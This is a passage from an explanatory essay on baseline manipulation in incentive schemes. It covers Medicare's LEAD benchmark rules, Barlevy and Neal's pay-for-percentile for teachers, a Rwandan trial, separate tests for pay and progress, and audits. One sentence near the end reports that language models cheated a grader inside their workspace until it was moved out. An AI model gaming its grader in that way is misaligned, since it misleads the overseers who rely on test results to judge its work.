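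In both cases, each dollar the group saves still raises its score by a dollar, so drift does not weaken the incentive of a group that stays. But if the scheme is voluntary, the errors no longer cancel out across groups, because those with fast-growing costs will tend to leave, and those with slow-growing costs will stay and collect payments for savings they didn't make.

CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, will start a voluntary scheme in January 2027 in which it will go ten years without recalculating groups' benchmarks from their latest spending, according to its *LEAD Model Overview*. CMS argues that frequent recalculation penalises successful groups and weakens their incentive to save.

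In CMS's *Long-Term Enhanced ACO Design (LEAD) Model Payment Factsheet*, the benchmark still moves, with a one-third weight on a preset growth rate, as in Medicare's main programme, and a two-thirds weight on actual national and regional spending. The model also limits how far the preset part can diverge from actual trends. These rules should reduce drift. In the second half of the scheme, CMS plans to base benchmarks less on each group's own history and more on standard rates.

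The starting figure comes from the three years before the scheme, 2024 to 2026. A group that already planned in 2026 to join could have raised its benchmark by spending more that year. Using only years that ended before anyone knew about the scheme would prevent this, but the figures would be older.

Resetting the baseline corrects drift but again gives groups a reason to hold back on savings. Suppose a programme costs $600 per patient once and then saves $100 a year, and the group keeps all of its measured savings. Under a ten-year freeze, a group that starts the programme in year 1 earns $1,000 per patient, for a profit of $400. If Medicare resets the benchmark to actual spending after five years, the group earns only $500 and loses $100. The same problem arises near the end of a freeze, because a programme that starts in year 8 earns only $300 before the scheme ends.

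Medicare's main programme limits the effect of its resets by adding part of a group's earlier savings back to its baseline. Payerchin (2026) reports in *Accountable care groups welcome final 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule* that a rule finalised in November 2026 raises that part from 50 to 75 percent. If no cap applies, the reward for the group in the earlier Medicare example would now shrink more slowly, to $187.50 a year per patient in its second agreement instead of $125, and to about $141 in its third instead of $62.50. An advocacy group quoted by Payerchin objects that the rule also cuts regional adjustments, which could weaken incentives for successful groups.

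### Pay for percentile

A baseline drawn from other agents' current results adjusts to new conditions without anyone resetting it. Barlevy and Neal (2011), in *Pay for Percentile*, propose using such a baseline to pay teachers. The education authority compares each pupil with pupils elsewhere who started the year with the same score in a similar class. If a pupil finishes ahead of 130 of the 200 pupils in her comparison set, her teacher scores 0.65 for her. The authority adds up the scores for all the teacher's pupils and pays a bonus proportional to the total.

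In effect, each pupil enters a contest against every pupil in the comparison set, and the teacher receives a small prize for each win. With one opponent per pupil, the prize that makes teachers work as hard as they should is

prize = R ÷ h(0)

R is the value to society, per pupil, of one more hour of teaching. h(0) is how much that hour raises the chance of winning when both teachers are working equally hard. If R is $10 and h(0) is 0.02, the prize is $500. Another hour then raises the teacher's expected pay by 0.02 × $500 = $10 per pupil, which is what the hour is worth to society. With 200 opponents, the authority divides the prize by 200, so each win pays $2.50.

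The result holds only if luck plays some part in who wins the contests. If luck hardly mattered, a tiny lead would almost guarantee a win, h(0) would be very large and the prize very small, and a teacher might do better by giving up. Barlevy and Neal also show that teachers who know how their ability compares with their rivals' will put in too little effort, although a bigger bonus may help.

Pay for percentile prevents teachers from lobbying for an easy target. Other teachers' results set the standard and the total bonus is fixed, so teachers as a group can't gain from a lower standard. Because the scheme uses ranks, they also gain nothing by persuading the testing agency to change the scale. In Denver, by contrast, teachers and principals negotiated targets for individual pupils.

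But the scheme still depends on an honest starting score. A pupil whose starting score is too low joins an easier comparison set, so a school that marks its own entry test has the same incentive to mark low as England's primaries. If a teacher keeps the same pupils for two years, good results in the first year move them into harder comparison sets in the second, and the ratchet effect returns. Barlevy and Neal acknowledge that their scheme does nothing to stop outright cheating.

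Ranks also can't show whether teaching as a whole is improving. If every teacher improves equally, the average percentile stays the same. The method works best across a whole state or a very large district, because the authority needs many similar pupils and classes.

### Collusion and sabotage

When two teachers compete only with each other, they can agree to work less. If both reduce their effort equally, each still expects to win half the contests and earn the same money. The authority could keep the pairings secret until the end of the year, but teachers might then lobby for a weak opponent. Barlevy and Neal expect large, anonymous comparison sets to make collusion less of a concern. An agreement among hundreds of teachers is hard to organise, and each of them could profit by breaking it.

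A larger set also reduces the reward for sabotage. In the example above, a teacher who caused one rival pupil to fall behind could gain the whole $500 in a contest between two, but only $2.50 in a set of 200.

A teacher can also hurt a rival by refusing to share a good lesson plan. Barlevy and Neal therefore warn against making teachers in the same school compete, and suggest that authorities could reward whole schools instead. They argue from theory and do not show how often teachers would collude or withhold help.

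### The Rwandan trial

Leaver and colleagues tested a contract that based half of a teacher's score on a version of pay for percentile. The other half depended on attendance, lesson planning and classroom teaching, which inspectors checked on unannounced visits. The top fifth of upper-primary teachers in each district won 100,000 Rwandan francs, about 15 percent of a year's salary. Teachers on the comparison contract received a flat 20,000 francs, so the two contracts cost the same on average.

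The researchers used two lotteries to separate the contract's effect on who applies from its effect on how well people work. The first lottery assigned 18 local job markets to advertise performance pay, fixed pay or a mixture. After the schools had hired, the second assigned 164 schools to one of the two contracts, whatever the advertisements had offered. Some people who had applied for fixed pay therefore worked under performance pay, and vice versa. Every recruit could also earn 80,000 francs for staying the year, so that nobody lost out from the second lottery.

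| Effect on pupils' scores, in standard deviations | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher works under performance pay | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Teacher applied for a job advertised with performance pay | −0.03 | 0.04 |

For new recruits, the total effect in the second year is 0.20. The evidence that the contract changed how they worked is fairly strong (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.28 for the second year), but the evidence that it attracted better teachers is weak (−0.05 to 0.16). The estimated effect of working under performance pay was smaller for existing staff, though the difference was not statistically significant.

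Better attendance probably explains part of the gain. Recruits under performance pay were at school 8 percentage points more often, though teachers there were already present nearly 90 percent of the time. They also taught slightly better in observed lessons, but were no more likely to have a lesson plan.

To protect the baseline, the researchers tested pupils before the second lottery, so no school knew whether a low starting score would help it. At the end of the first year, they included previously untested pupils in the sample to discourage teachers from concentrating on the original ones. The second year's starting scores came from the first year's final tests, on which the bonus schools had wanted to do well. This discouraged deliberate underperformance, but good teaching in one year also made the next year's contest harder for whoever taught those pupils.

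The trial used the same tests to decide the bonuses and to measure the effect. Outside examiners ran them, which limits cheating, but teachers who could win a bonus still had more reason to coach pupils for the test than teachers on fixed pay. Some of the 0.16 effect could therefore come from test technique.

Because the trial compared percentile pay with fixed pay, it also doesn't show whether percentiles are better than another baseline. In *Pay by Design*, a randomised trial in 216 schools in western China, teachers paid by percentile outperformed those paid for their class's average score or average gain, and pupils throughout the class benefited. In another Chinese trial, *The impact of pay-for-percentile incentive on low-achieving students in rural China*, teachers earned more for improving the results of weaker pupils. Average scores rose by 0.10 standard deviations and weaker pupils'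 scores by 0.15.

### Separate tests for pay and progress

Coaching is hard to prevent when one test has to serve two purposes, as Neal (2013) explains in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*. If pupils average 60 on one year's test and 65 on a completely new test the next year, they may know more, or the new test may be easier. To tell which, testing agencies reuse questions or try them out beforehand, and a test often repeats 20 percent or more of the previous year's questions. The repeated questions are meant to represent the whole test, so the old paper is also ideal for drilling pupils.

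Neal proposes two tests. One would repeat questions to track progress over time, and no teacher's pay would depend on it. The other would determine pay and would have new questions in unpredictable formats every year. This second test couldn't show whether this year's pupils know more than last year's, but it could rank pupils who took it on the same day, which is all that pay for percentile requires. Barlevy and Neal suggest giving the tracking test only to random samples of schools, which would also reduce its cost.

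Research on existing schemes supports separating the two. Neal reports that after a test begins to affect teachers, scores on it typically rise, while scores on other tests of the same subject often rise much more slowly or not at all. He concedes that this doesn't prove coaching, because the tests never cover exactly the same material.

Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, argue that evidence of a test's validity from low-stakes use is not enough to justify using it to hold schools accountable. A separate test would help, but it wouldn't stop a teacher from changing answers or neglecting skills that neither test covers.

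### Audits and surprise measurement

When the agent supplies its own baseline data, someone else needs to check them. Suppose a false diagnosis earns a medical group $100, and an auditor checks one record in 20. If the auditor finds the false entry, the group returns the $100 and pays a fine F. On average, the group gains

0.95 × $100 − 0.05 × F

so lying is unprofitable only if the fine is more than $1,900, or 19 times the gain. The auditor can check more records and charge a smaller fine, but that costs more. A large fine also punishes honest mistakes unless the auditor can tell them from lies.

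Keeping the records away from the agent can make much of this checking unnecessary. England withholds entry scores from schools for a similar reason, and Thaman reduced language models' cheating by moving the grader outside their workspace. But neither audits nor secure records would have stopped Rumford's paper mill from manipulating its baseline, because its meter readings were genuine.

Unpredictable timing would have been a better defence against Rumford. The mill knew which five days would set its baseline, and expected to spend $24,000 a day on extra power. If the grid operator had instead picked five days at random from the previous six months, about 130 business days, and revealed them only afterwards, the mill would have had to buy extra power on all 130 days to be sure of the same inflated baseline. That would have cost $3.12 million, more than the roughly $2.84 million it went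 on to receive as its share of the payments.
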